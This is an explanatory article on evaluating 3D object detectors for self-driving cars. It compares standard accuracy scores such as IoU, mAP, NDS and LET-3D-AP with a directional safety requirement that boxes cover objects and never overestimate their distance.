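# Safety requirements for object detection in autonomous vehicles: covering objects and not overestimating their distance

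## What an object detector tells a self-driving car, and what a distance error costs

In an autonomous vehicle, an object detector is software that turns camera images and laser scans into a list of the things around the car, each with a position and a size. The rest of the driving software steers and brakes largely by that list. No detector gets every position and size right, so anyone putting one on the road has to decide which errors are tolerable. Developers mostly evaluate detectors using accuracy scores that typically count a half-metre error the same in either direction. In *USC* ("uncompromising spatial constraints"), Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) proposed a safety requirement that depends on the direction of the error.

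### From the sensors to the brakes

A conventional self-driving system is a chain of programs, each working on the output of the one before. Cameras, radar and lidar (a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses) supply the raw measurements. Perception software combines them into a "world model", typically a list with one entry for each road user or other movable object nearby (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021, *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving*). Planning software then works from the world model.

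Autoware's reference implementation, an open-source driving system, splits the perception step further. For each frame, its detector outputs each object's position, orientation and speed. A tracker links detections of the same object across frames, and a trajectory predictor then extrapolates each object's path. The planner uses all of this to compute a path and a speed for the car. A control module comes last, which in the older Apollo 3.0 system turns the planned trajectory into throttle and brake commands.

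The chain can absorb some errors. If Autoware's detector suddenly stops producing output, an interpolator fills the gap from the tracker, so one bad frame doesn't remove objects from the list. A tracker can also smooth out errors that vary from frame to frame, but it does little to correct a steady error. If the detector places a truck two metres too far away in every frame, the tracker will place it too far away as well. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) argues that a planner cannot reliably avoid obstacles that the detector missed, misplaced or made too small, unless it becomes so cautious that it drives badly. The planner can't tell which boxes are wrong, so it would have to keep extra distance from all of them.

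Not every current system is divided so cleanly into modules. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla scrapped its older code in favour of an end-to-end architecture, in which one trained model goes from sensor data to driving. Waymo has kept more structure. The slides in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) show an encoder that merges the sensor data and passes objects, among other things, to the decoder that outputs driving actions. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai argues that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks. A requirement on detectors can't be applied to a model that goes from pixels to steering without producing boxes, but many end-to-end models still produce them as an intermediate task, which developers train jointly with the planning.

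### Boxes, ground truth and two views of the road

The detector describes each object by an upright box, which Liao and colleagues write as seven numbers: three coordinates for the centre, the length, width and height, and the rotation angle about the vertical axis. One angle is enough because the box never tilts. A box only roughly matches the shape of a cyclist, but it gives the planner a definite volume to avoid.

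Positions are relative to the ego vehicle, the car whose detector is under test. Liao and colleagues treat it as a point at the origin of the coordinates, so "near" and "far" mean near to and far from that point.

The detector has to estimate part of every box. From behind a truck, the sensors pick up the rear doors and very little of the length, so the detector infers the rest from what it learned in training. A box can therefore have exactly the right centre and still put the near face in the wrong place. If a truck straight ahead is 10 m long and its box has the same centre but is only 8 m long, the back of the truck is 1 m closer than the back of the box. For this reason, Tanaka, Minoda and colleagues at the self-driving company TIER IV argue in *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) that motion planning should be based on the surface nearest the ego vehicle, and they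 use the distance to that surface instead of to the centre.

To find such errors, testers compare the detector's boxes with the ground truth, which is the set of boxes that human annotators have drawn around the objects in recorded sensor data. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) points out that ground truth is needed only for the evaluation. A car in ordinary service has none, so developers have to determine beforehand, on recordings or in simulation, how the detector's boxes deviate from it. In this field, a "prediction" is any box that the detector outputs for an object as it is now. The trajectory predictor forecasts where the object will go.

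The tester must also decide which prediction to compare with which ground-truth object, a step called matching. A common rule pairs boxes whose centres lie within a set distance of each other. An object with a matching prediction is a true positive. A prediction with no matching object is a false positive, or ghost, and an object with no matching prediction is a false negative, or miss. A badly misplaced box counts as two errors, because the object is recorded as a miss and the box as a ghost.

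Misses and ghosts are errors about whether an object exists. Hoss and colleagues distinguish them from errors of classification, such as labelling a pedestrian as a cyclist, and errors of state, such as a wrong speed. Errors in position and size are also errors of state. The requirement of Liao and colleagues covers these two, but only for objects the detector found, so another score is needed to measure misses, such as a pedestrian who was not detected at all.

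Comparing two boxes in three dimensions is awkward, so Liao and colleagues flatten them in two ways. The perspective view is the scene on an image plane, as a forward camera takes it. If $x$ points to the right, $y$ is vertical and $z$ points straight ahead, a point in the world lands at

$$(a, b) = \left(\frac{f x}{z}, \frac{f y}{z}\right),$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Dividing by $z$ makes distant things small, and it also throws the distance away. A surface 2 m wide at 10 m and one 4 m wide at 20 m both come out with a width of $0.2f$. The bird's-eye view is the scene from above. It drops the height and leaves a rectangle on the ground for each box, so it preserves distance but cannot show whether a box is tall enough. A box that looks fine in one view can be badly wrong in the other.

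### What two metres cost

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle in its lane. The brakes take hold half a second after the planner reacts, and the car covers 7.5 m in that time. It then slows at 6 m/s², which takes another $15^2 / (2 \times 6) = 18.75$ m, so it needs 26.25 m in total to stop. The planner reacts when the detector's distance estimate falls to 27 m, which leaves 0.75 m to spare.

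These numbers are realistic. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It uses the same 6 m/s² deceleration for most of these vehicles to determine which collisions with cutting-in road users they must avoid. It allows 0.1 s to start emergency braking and 0.3 s to reach full deceleration. With those figures, the car would stop in about 22.5 m, so half a second is somewhat slow. If the car responded faster, the planner could wait longer before reacting, and the same distance error would do the same harm.

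Now let the detector be wrong about the distance, by the same amount in every frame.

| Error in the distance | True distance when the planner reacts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m too near | 29 m | stops 2.75 m short |
| none | 27 m | stops 0.75 m short |
| 1 m too far | 26 m | hits at 1.7 m/s |
| 2 m too far | 25 m | hits at 3.9 m/s |
| 4 m too far | 23 m | hits at 6.2 m/s |

A measure that considers only the size of an error rates the two 2 m errors the same, but the underestimate leaves a slightly long gap in front of the bumper, while the overestimate leads to a collision at 14 km/h. Tanaka and colleagues call these safe and unsafe misdetections, and they class overestimated distances as unsafe, along with misses. Underestimates can still cause problems by making the car brake unnecessarily. In the third row of the table, the 8 m box on the 10 m truck has exactly the right centre, but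 the car still hits the truck at 1.7 m/s.

Once an overestimate $e$ exceeds the 0.75 m to spare, the impact speed in metres per second is

$$v = \sqrt{2 \times 6 \times (e - 0.75)}.$$

Impact speed grows with the square root of the error beyond the margin, so it rises fastest just past the margin. With an error one metre beyond it, the car hits at 3.5 m/s, and the next metre adds only 1.4 m/s. The consequences are therefore negligible for only a small range of errors past the margin.

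A correct estimate in the next frame can come too late to prevent a collision. At 15 m/s, overestimating the distance by 2 m is equivalent to reacting 0.13 s late, and the car uses up its spare 0.75 m in 0.05 s. Suppose the obstacle is 27 m away and the detector puts it at 29 m, so the planner does nothing. A tenth of a second later, the detector correctly puts the obstacle at 25.5 m. The planner reacts at once, but the car still hits the obstacle at 3 m/s.

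A sensible planner would start to slow down well before the last possible moment, so an overestimate of 2 m might do no harm. With this extra room, it takes a larger overestimate to cause a collision, but every metre of overestimate still reduces the room, whereas underestimates increase it.

### A corner that looks like open road

The same problem occurs sideways. Liao and colleagues (2026) illustrate it with a truck ahead of the ego vehicle and two imperfect boxes for it. The boxes overlap the truck equally well and their centres are equally far off, so the standard measures rate them equally. However, one box is too far away and leaves part of the truck's near side uncovered. A planner using that box would treat the uncovered part of the truck as free space.

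How much this matters again depends on the margin. Planners in robotics commonly keep some clearance around obstacles, and Tanaka and colleagues set theirs at 0.5 m. If a van parked at the roadside juts into the lane and the detector's box omits its outermost 0.6 m, a path planned 0.5 m clear of the box runs 0.1 m inside the van. If the box instead extends 0.6 m too far into the lane, the car passes 1.1 m from the van, or waits behind it if the street is too narrow.

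Rotation error alone can also leave an object's corners outside its box. If the box for a parked 12 m bus has the right centre and dimensions but its angle is off by 5 degrees, one end of the box swings out of the lane by about $6 \sin 5° \approx 0.52$ m. This leaves the real corner outside the box and is enough to use up the half-metre of clearance. For a pedestrian half a metre across, the same 5 degrees shifts the edge by about 2 cm. Tanaka and colleagues criticise existing scores for often treating rotation errors identically for large and small objects.

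An uncovered corner need not cause a collision, because the planner may receive more than boxes. In Autoware, the perception software also sends it the points of obstacles to avoid and a grid that marks blind spots and free space. Laser points from the corner of the van may therefore reach the planner even though the box leaves that corner out. However, the detector still has to meet its requirements without relying on these other inputs.

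The box's accuracy on the far side of the object matters much less. A car approaching a truck from behind will reach the back of the truck first, so its braking hardly depends on whether the box ends at the real front bumper or a metre beyond it. Liao and colleagues therefore don't require perfect alignment, only what keeps the car away from the edges facing it: each box must cover the whole object as seen from the ego vehicle and be no farther away than the object.

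## What the usual accuracy scores measure, and what they leave out

Developers mostly compare 3D object detectors by two scores, mean average precision (mAP) and the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives average precision as the standard metric for 3D detection. When Liao and colleagues compared nine detectors in 2026, they reported mAP and NDS alongside their own safety score. To calculate either mAP or NDS, a tester first has to decide which boxes count as detections.

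### When a box counts as a detection

Many benchmarks decide this by overlap. The intersection over union (IoU) of a prediction $P$ and a ground-truth box $G$ is the volume they share, divided by the volume they take up together:

$$\mathrm{IoU}(P, G) = \frac{\mathrm{Vol}(P \cap G)}{\mathrm{Vol}(P) + \mathrm{Vol}(G) - \mathrm{Vol}(P \cap G)}.$$

It is 1 for a perfect box and 0 for a box that doesn't touch the object.

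Suppose a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide is straight ahead of the ego vehicle, facing the same way, and occupies the road from 20.0 m to 24.5 m. Prediction A is the correct box moved 1 m nearer, so it runs from 19.0 m to 23.5 m. Prediction B is the correct box moved 1 m farther away, from 21.0 m to 25.5 m. Each overlaps the car along 3.5 m, and each takes up 5.5 m of road together with the car. The width and height cancel, so

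$$\mathrm{IoU}(A, G) = \mathrm{IoU}(B, G) = \frac{3.5}{5.5} \approx 0.64.$$

Only B overestimates the distance, the kind of error that led to collisions in the earlier braking example. Both predictions have the same IoU because it depends on how much the predicted and true boxes overlap, regardless of the direction of the error.

The organisers of each benchmark set the overlap that counts as a match. For KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, *Object Detection Evaluation 2012* gives 70% for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists. A and B are both below the car threshold at 0.64, so either one would count as a ghost and the car as a miss. The Waymo Open Dataset also uses 3D IoU. TUMTraf, a benchmark recorded at an intersection near Munich, uses it too, but with a threshold of only 0.1 for every class. Liao and colleagues raised that threshold to 0.7 for cars before using the benchmark.

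The nuScenes dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, has a different rule. Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, matched boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground. With the same axes as before, this distance is

$$\mathrm{TE}(P, G) = \sqrt{(x_P - x_G)^2 + (z_P - z_G)^2}.$$

The same quantity serves as the translation error of a matched box. They dropped IoU because, for small objects, it can be zero even when the box is only slightly off. If a pedestrian is half a metre across and the box is half a metre off, the IoU is zero, the same as for a box many metres away. When they applied KITTI's IoU thresholds to published detectors, the scores for pedestrians and bicycles were zero, so the detectors couldn't be ranked on those classes.

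A and B both have a translation error of 1.0 m, so centre matching can't distinguish between them either. The table shows how far an otherwise perfect box for this car can move along the car's length before it stops matching.

| Matching rule | Largest shift that still matches | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| IoU of 0.7 (KITTI, cars) | 0.8 m | neither matches |
| IoU of 0.1 (TUMTraf) | 3.7 m | both match |
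| Centres less than 0.5 m or 1 m apart (nuScenes) | just under 0.5 m or 1 m | neither matches |
| Centres less than 2 m or 4 m apart (nuScenes) | just under 2 m or 4 m | both match |

The choice of rule greatly affects the score for other errors. Tanaka and colleagues scored the same imperfect boxes under both rules. Turning the box of a large vehicle by 30 degrees did not lower the centre-based score, but reduced the IoU-based score to zero. A displaced box with an IoU of 0.55 received a perfect IoU-based score but a centre-based score of 0.25.

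Both rules can also reject a box that would serve the planner well. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a detector that finds only the rear end of a truck. If the truck is 12 m long and the box covers the last 4 m, the centre is 4 m off and the IoU is 0.33. With common thresholds, such as 2 m for centre distance or 0.5 for IoU, the tester would count the truck as missed and the box as a false positive, even though the box exactly locates the surface that the ego vehicle could hit.

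### From matches to mAP

With the matches settled, the tester counts true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN). Precision is the share of predictions that are right, and recall is the share of objects that the detector found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN}.$$

Each prediction comes with a confidence score, which should be higher the more likely the box is to be right. Developers can discard all boxes that score below a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off generally leads to fewer false detections but more missed objects, so a single pair of precision and recall values depends on both the cut-off and the detector.

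Average precision (AP) gets around this by covering all cut-offs. Suppose there are four cars and the detector outputs five boxes. In order of falling confidence, they are a hit, a hit, a ghost, a hit and a ghost. The first two boxes alone give a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5. The first four give 0.75 for both. With all five, precision drops to 0.6 and recall stays at 0.75, since the detector never found the fourth car. AP is the area under the curve of precision $p$ against recall $r$:

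$$\mathrm{AP} = \int_0^1 p(r)\, dr.$$

Testers usually smooth the curve by taking, at each recall, the best precision at that recall or any higher one. Here that gives 1 up to a recall of 0.5, then 0.75 up to 0.75, then nothing, so AP is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 0.75 \approx 0.69$. The mAP is the mean of AP over the object classes. In nuScenes it is also a mean over the four distance thresholds:

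$$\mathrm{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C||D|} \sum_{c \in C} \sum_{d \in D} \mathrm{AP}_{c,d}, \qquad D = \{0.5, 1, 2, 4\}\ \text{m}.$$

Papers that report "mAP" often compute it differently. KITTI's organisers originally averaged precision at eleven recall levels, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. *Disentangling Monocular 3D Object Detection* (2019) pointed out that a single correct detection is enough for 100% precision at a recall level of 0. A detector that found one car out of thousands could therefore get an AP of 1/11, or about 9%. The paper proposed 40 levels that exclude 0, and KITTI switched to them in October 2019. *SpikeSMOKE* (2025), a paper on single-camera object detection, still reports 11-point AP on KITTI, though it lists only ten levels, from 0.1 to 1.

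Image benchmarks also differ in how they compute average precision. According to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), PASCAL VOC used eleven recall levels and an IoU threshold of 0.5, while COCO uses 101 levels and averages over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Papers often write mAP@50 for the single threshold and mAP@50:95 for the averaged range, as in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025). The nuScenes version leaves out the parts of the precision-recall curve where precision or recall is below 10%.

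A class with no objects in the tested range can lower the overall score. No nuScenes scene has a construction vehicle within 10 m of the ego vehicle, so a test limited to that range gives the class an AP of zero under the original protocol. With ten classes, even a flawless detector would then have a mean AP of at most 0.9. Liao and colleagues therefore dropped such classes from their near-range tests.

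AP also covers every cut-off but doesn't help a developer choose the one a car has to run with. Deniz and Koçyiğit (2026), in *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation*, lowered their detector's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.2. The number of boxes on the nuScenes validation data rose from 143,012 to 277,291, and mAP improved by 0.031. Adding boxes at the bottom of the ranking rarely lowers AP, because they can add recall without lowering the precision already reached above them. But the validation data contain only about 122,000 objects in range, so a planner that treated all 277,291 boxes as real would probably brake often for objects that aren't there.

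### The nuScenes errors and NDS

mAP uses position only to decide whether a box matches. In nuScenes, a box 1.1 m off and one 1.9 m off both match at 2 m and 4 m and fail at the two tighter thresholds, so mAP treats them the same. Caesar and colleagues therefore added five error measures for matched boxes, all computed with the 2 m threshold:

- translation error, the distance between centres in metres;
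- scale error, which is 1 minus the IoU after the tester has lined up the two boxes' centres and angles;
- orientation error, in radians;
- velocity error, in metres per second;
- attribute error, the share of wrong labels for things like whether a person is sitting or standing.

The tester averages each error within a class and then across classes. NDS combines the five means $m_i$ with mAP, which gets half the weight:

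$$\mathrm{NDS} = \frac{1}{10}\left[5\,\mathrm{mAP} + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\bigl(1 - \min(1, m_i)\bigr)\right].$$

Two detectors from the original paper show what this adds. PointPillars, which uses lidar, and MonoDIS, which uses camera images, had almost the same mAP, 0.305 and 0.304. Their mean translation errors were 0.52 m and 0.74 m, and their velocity errors 0.32 m/s and 1.55 m/s. With all five errors included,

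$$\mathrm{NDS}_{\text{PointPillars}} = \tfrac{1}{10}(1.525 + 0.48 + 0.71 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 0.63) \approx 0.453,$$

$$\mathrm{NDS}_{\text{MonoDIS}} = \tfrac{1}{10}(1.52 + 0.26 + 0.74 + 0.45 + 0 + 0.87) = 0.384.$$

MonoDIS's velocity term is zero because any mean error above 1 contributes nothing, so doubling its velocity errors would not have changed the score. The translation error is similarly limited because it is averaged only over boxes that match an object within 2 m. A box 3 m off is left out of that average and lowers mAP instead.

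### What the scores are good for

The usual scores count missed objects, which a requirement on position does not. In nuScenes, a detector that found one car in ten and placed that one perfectly would have an AP of zero for cars, because its recall would never get above 10%. Detecting objects that aren't there also lowers mAP, at least if the detector is confident about them. Liao and colleagues kept NDS as half of their combined safety score for this reason.

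The usual scores also rank detectors on a common scale, which is what their designers mainly wanted. Liao and colleagues criticise IoU and translation error on safety grounds but call them effective for ranking average localization. The breakdown of the scores can help developers find what to fix. Deniz and Koçyiğit fitted boxes to lidar points by simple rules, which gave an mAP of 0.298 and an NDS of 0.348. When they replaced the boxes' geometry with that of a trained detector and kept the same underlying image detections, mAP rose to 0.413 and NDS to 0.555. Most of the original detector's weakness therefore lay in measuring objects it had already found in the images.

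An average over classes can hide a serious weakness in one of them. In the 2019 comparison, PointPillars and MonoDIS had about the same mAP, but PointPillars had an AP of only 1.1% for bicycles, while MonoDIS reached 24.5%. For cars, PointPillars had an AP of 68.4%.

The usual scores leave out some objects. nuScenes counts vehicles only within 50 m, pedestrians and two-wheelers within 40 m, and cones and barriers within 30 m, and it excludes any object that returned no lidar or radar signal. Police vehicles aren't among its ten classes, so, as Deniz and Koçyiğit note, a correct box on a police car lowers the score. KITTI ranks detectors on its "moderate" level, which leaves out objects less than 25 pixels high and those that are hard to see. The top entry on its ranking for cars in images, from a 2025 paper, has an AP of 98.06% at that level. Because AP is not a miss rate and the hardest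 cars aren't in the test, this score doesn't mean that the detector misses one car in fifty.

### Nearer and farther count the same

Two detectors that are flawless except for distance can get the same scores even if one places every object exactly 1 m too near, like prediction A, and the other exactly 1 m too far, like prediction B. If the objects are well apart, both detectors fail at the 0.5 m and 1 m thresholds and score perfectly at 2 m and 4 m, so both have an mAP of 0.5. The translation term is 0 and the other four are 1, so both have an NDS of 0.65. A detector that missed half of all objects at random but made no other errors would have a lower mAP than these two, about 0.44, but a higher NDS, 0.72.

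The scores can also be the same for a box that is too short and one that is too long. The 8 m box on the 10 m truck from the earlier example has a translation error of zero and an IoU of 0.8, which clears KITTI's threshold for cars. A 12.5 m box with the same centre gets the same scores. The short box puts the back of the truck 1 m too far away, and the long one puts it 1.25 m too near.

Tanaka and colleagues tested whether this matters for driving. They used nuPlan, a driving dataset with a closed-loop test in which the vehicle acts on what it receives. They gave a planner the dataset's ground-truth boxes, then shifted some of them by 0.6 m.

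| Boxes shifted | mAP | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100.0 | 0.9277 |
| within 20 m, nearer | 83.2 | 0.9354 |
| within 20 m, farther | 83.3 | 0.8578 |
| beyond 20 m, nearer | 77.3 | 0.9310 |
| beyond 20 m, farther | 77.3 | 0.9248 |

For objects within 20 m, mAP hardly depended on the direction of the shift, but the driving score fell only when the shift placed objects farther away. When it placed them nearer, the score rose slightly because the measures related to collision risk improved. mAP was lowest for errors beyond 20 m, which barely affected the driving. The experiment used artificial errors and a single planner, so the exact figures won't carry over to other systems, but it shows that two sets of boxes with practically the same mAP can lead to clearly different driving.

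### LET-3D-AP, a score that sets depth errors aside

Waymo's *LET-3D-AP* (2022) does treat distance separately, but for a different purpose. It proposes a "longitudinal error tolerant" version of average precision, which gives camera-only detectors credit for cars they find but place at the wrong distance. A single camera image gives an object's direction much more precisely than its depth, so a detector may get a car's size and angle right but place it metres too near or too far. IoU matching counts that as both a missed car and a false detection.

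The tester splits the error between the two centres into a part along the line of sight to the object, $e_{\text{lon}}$, and a sideways part. Only the first gets a tolerance $T$, which is a percentage of the object's distance with a fixed minimum for near objects. The researchers chose a percentage because they assumed that camera depth errors grow roughly in proportion to distance. They then defined a "longitudinal affinity",

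$$a = 1 - \min\left(\frac{|e_{\text{lon}}|}{T},\ 1\right),$$

which is 1 for a perfect depth and 0 at the limit of the tolerance or beyond. If it is above zero, the tester slides the prediction along its own line of sight until its centre is as close as possible to the true one, and only then computes the IoU. LET-3D-AP is the average precision that results, with no deduction for the sliding. A stricter version, LET-3D-APL, multiplies precision by the mean affinity of the matched boxes. Waymo used the stricter version to pick the winners of its 2022 challenge for camera-only detectors.

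With a 10% tolerance, the camera-only detector BEVFormer's AP rose from 50.7% to 82.9% for vehicles and from 22.3% to 71.1% for pedestrians. PointPillars' AP for vehicles rose only from 78.6% to 80.7%, because its lidar already measured depth well. So BEVFormer had found many of the vehicles that the ordinary score counted as misses. The researchers suggest that it might work better than PointPillars for the rest of the driving system, provided that system is robust enough to errors in location. That is a big condition, and PointPillars still scored higher on LET-3D-APL at the same tolerance, 76.7% to 68.8%.

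For predictions A and B, the car's centre is at 22.25 m, so a 10% tolerance is about 2.2 m. Sliding moves both boxes exactly onto the car. Both then have an IoU of 1 and an affinity of 0.55, so these scores again don't distinguish A from B.

The formula treats overestimates and underestimates of distance equally because it takes the absolute value of the error along the line of sight. A safety rule has to keep the sign of that error, which shows whether the detected position is too close to the ego vehicle or too far from it. With a 10% tolerance, LET-3D-AP gives full credit for a 2 m overestimate on any car more than 20 m away, even though an overestimate of that size caused a collision in the braking example.

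## The requirement: cover the object and do not place it farther away

*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) defines a detector as safe if it meets two requirements. Its boxes must "entirely cover their corresponding ground truths from the AV's perspective" (AV is the autonomous vehicle), and no box may be farther away than the object it represents, though it may be nearer.

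They require this because, if every object is covered and no box is farther away than its object, the planner should react at least as safely as it would if it knew the true distances. In the earlier braking example, this is the row where the car stops 2.75 m short instead of 0.75 m.

There is also a commercial reason for this requirement. In mass production, different companies often build the detector and the planner, and they have to agree on how much buffer the planner adds around each box. They have less to negotiate if the detector errs only by placing objects too close.

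Liao and colleagues present the rule as an addition to the accuracy scores. A detector could satisfy the rule alone by placing every box just in front of the bumper, which would prevent the car from ever moving.

The preprint has several versions, so readers who look up the wording may find a different text. The default download is the 2022 paper, and the fourth version is the 2024 paper, *USC*.

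### Three conditions on a pair of boxes

A tester needs conditions on coordinates to check the rule by computer. Liao and colleagues use three, one in the perspective view and two in the bird's-eye view.

**Enclosure.** The tester projects the eight corners of the predicted box onto the image plane, takes the smallest and largest horizontal and vertical coordinates, and draws the upright rectangle they define. The ground-truth box gets a rectangle in the same way. The predicted rectangle must contain the true one:

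$$G^{PV} \subset P^{PV}.$$

**Distance.** Seen from above, each box becomes a rectangle on the ground. If the road undulates and the box tilts, the tester uses the smallest rectangle around its outline. The closest point $v_P$ of the prediction must be no farther from the ego vehicle than the closest point $v_G$ of the object:

$$\lVert v_P \rVert \le \lVert v_G \rVert.$$

Seen from above, the sides of the prediction that face the ego vehicle must not cross the sides of the object that face the vehicle.

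The 2022 text measures distance to the closest corner and takes the two sides that meet there as the facing sides. Liao and colleagues' 2026 restatement instead uses the closest point and the outermost corners visible to the ego vehicle. For a car straight ahead, the closest point is in the middle of its rear face, and the two rear corners are equally far away. This difference can change whether a detection meets the requirement, as a later example shows.

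The earlier predictions A and B are a simple test. The car is 2 m wide and occupies the road from 20.0 m to 24.5 m. A is the same box 1 m nearer, and B is the same box 1 m farther away. Suppose the car is 1.5 m tall and the camera sits behind the windscreen, 1.3 m above a flat road. With focal length $f$, and with heights measured from the centre of the image:

| | True car | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
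| Left and right edges | ±0.050$f$ | ±0.053$f$ | ±0.048$f$ |
| Top edge | 0.0100$f$ | 0.0105$f$ | 0.0095$f$ |
| Bottom edge | −0.065$f$ | −0.068$f$ | −0.062$f$ |
| Closest point | 20 m | 19 m | 21 m |
| Facing sides cross the car's rear face | – | no | no |
| Verdict | – | passes | fails |

A is slightly larger than the car in the image and closer on the ground, so it passes. B is too small in the image and too far away, so it fails.

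The conditions have no tolerance. A box that fits perfectly except for being 1 cm too far away fails, just as B does. Tanaka and colleagues use a more lenient matching rule, in which a box that is too far away counts as unsafe only when its nearest surface is off by more than a set margin.

### What goes wrong without each condition

A predicted box can enclose an object in the image and still be too far away. A box 4 m wide at 40 m spans the same horizontal angle as a car 2 m wide at 20 m. If the box is also tall enough, it encloses the car in the image even though it is 20 m too far away.

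To hide the car's lower edge from twice the distance, the underside of the box has to be 2.6 m below the camera instead of 1.3 m, which on a flat road is 1.3 m underground. If every box stood exactly on a flat road, the enclosure condition alone would therefore rule out this case.

But a detector also estimates height, and smaller overestimates of distance require only small errors in the box's size and position. A box placed at 21 m, a metre too far away, can enclose the car if it is 10 cm too wide and 7.5 cm too tall, with its underside 6.5 cm below the road. Nobody would notice these errors by eye, but the distance condition rejects the box.

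However, the distance condition depends on only one point, so a rotated box can satisfy it with a single corner. For example, a truck 10 m long and 2.5 m wide is straight ahead, with its rear doors at 20 m. The detector gets the centre and dimensions exactly right but the heading wrong by 10 degrees. One rear corner of the box is then closer than the truck, at 19.86 m, so the distance condition holds. The rotated box also looks wider from behind because part of its side is now visible, so its rectangle in the image still encloses the truck's.

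On the ground, the box misses the left end of the rear doors. Along the truck's left edge, the box begins at 24.9 m, so the planner would treat almost 5 m of truck there as free road. The no-crossing condition catches this error because the facing sides of the box cross the line of the rear doors.

That condition isn't enough on its own either, because an absence of crossings doesn't show which box is in front. B's near face is parallel to the car's and a metre behind it, so the two faces never cross.

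In the remaining combination, a box meets the distance and no-crossing conditions but does not enclose the object. Suppose the box for a van begins 10 cm in front of the van but omits the right-hand 0.6 m of the van's width. The box's closest point is near enough and its sides cross nothing, but part of the van is uncovered. Enclosure is also the only one of the three conditions that involves height.

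### Why the box need not contain the whole object

A simpler rule would require the predicted box to contain the true box in all three dimensions. Any box that met this rule would also satisfy the requirement, because it would enclose the object in the image, its closest point could not be farther away than the object's, and its facing sides could not cut through the object's facing sides.

Liao and colleagues reject that rule as stricter than necessary, because a car can avoid a collision by avoiding the surfaces facing it. Suppose a 12 m truck is straight ahead with its rear doors 20 m away. The box is as wide and tall as the truck but extends only from 19.9 m to 23.9 m. It leaves out two thirds of the truck, like the earlier 4 m box that the usual matching rules rejected. But it satisfies all three conditions, and a planner braking for it would stop in time.

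The same short box fails if the truck is in the next lane, 3.5 m to the right. Part of the truck's side is now in view, and its far end appears at $2.25f/32 \approx 0.070f$ to the right of the image centre. The short box reaches inward only to $2.25f/23.9 \approx 0.094f$, so it leaves uncovered the front of the truck, which a car could hit if it changed lanes too early. The detector therefore has to cover the truck's length only when that length is visible.

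One objection is that a car overtaking the truck needs to know where the truck ends, even while its front is hidden. Liao and colleagues reply that this is more a matter of efficiency than safety, and that the hidden sides come into view during the manoeuvre, when the requirement starts to apply to them.

The second half of that reply is better than the first. Suppose the car is driving at 20 m/s on a two-lane road and passes the truck 5 m/s faster than the truck is moving. The 8.1 m of truck missing from the box adds 1.6 seconds in the oncoming lane, during which an oncoming car at 20 m/s comes about 65 m closer. A planner that relied on the short box to accept the gap would have made a dangerous decision. It can still drop back when the truck's side comes into view, provided that the detector then gets the length right and there is still room behind the truck. The requirement is therefore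 enough for safe overtaking only if the planner doesn't commit to passing before the truck's length is visible.

Liao and colleagues also say that containment in the bird's-eye view would be enough on its own, though again stricter than necessary. They are right about the footprint but not about coverage as the camera sees it, because a box can contain a truck's whole footprint and be only half as tall as the truck.

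### Are the conditions necessary and sufficient?

The 2022 paper claims that the three conditions are necessary (every box that meets the requirement passes them) and sufficient (every box that passes them meets the requirement). Simple calculations show that both parts of this claim need qualification.

Start with A, the box that is 1 m too near, and move the camera from the windscreen to the roof, 1.8 m above the road. The car's roof is now 0.3 m below the camera. When a camera looks down on a flat surface, the far edge appears higher in the image than the near edge, so the top of the car's rectangle comes from the far edge of its roof:

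$$-\frac{0.3f}{24.5} \approx -0.01224f.$$

The far edge of A is a metre nearer, so it appears slightly lower, at

$$-\frac{0.3f}{23.5} \approx -0.01277f.$$

A sliver of the car's roof therefore sticks out above the box, and A fails enclosure. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the sliver is about half a pixel high, and a box 1.2 cm taller would have passed. Only the camera has moved; the car, the prediction and the distances are the same as before.

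The effect is larger for low objects close by. If a traffic cone 0.7 m tall and 0.4 m deep is 10 m in front of the same roof camera, an equal-sized box placed 1 m too near leaves about 11 of the cone's 74 pixels uncovered at the top. The box would have to be more than 10 cm taller to meet the requirement.

The word "necessary" is defensible if the requirement is taken literally, because the sliver is uncovered from the camera's position and A therefore breaks the wording as well as the formula. But the wording is then stricter than its rationale. A planner that received A would brake earlier than it would for the true box, and the uncovered sliver is at the far end of the roof, where the car can't hit it without first going through everything nearer. So a failure under these conditions doesn't always mean danger.

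A pass doesn't always mean safety either. A detector could give the 10 m truck with its rear doors at 20 m a box of the right size, but with its heading wrong by 30 degrees and its centre 1 m too near and 0.5 m too far right. The box's nearest corner is 19.1 m away, to the right of the truck, and the box is wide enough in the image to enclose the truck. But its left side runs diagonally past the right end of the rear doors and then through the truck's body behind them.

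The box passes the 2026 version because the only side of the truck in view is the rear face, and no side of the box crosses it. But the box begins at 22.4 m in line with the middle of the truck and at 24.5 m in line with the truck's left edge, so a planner steering left would treat up to 4.5 m of the truck as free road. The box fails the 2022 version, which also checks one of the truck's flanks, because the box's diagonal side cuts through both flanks.

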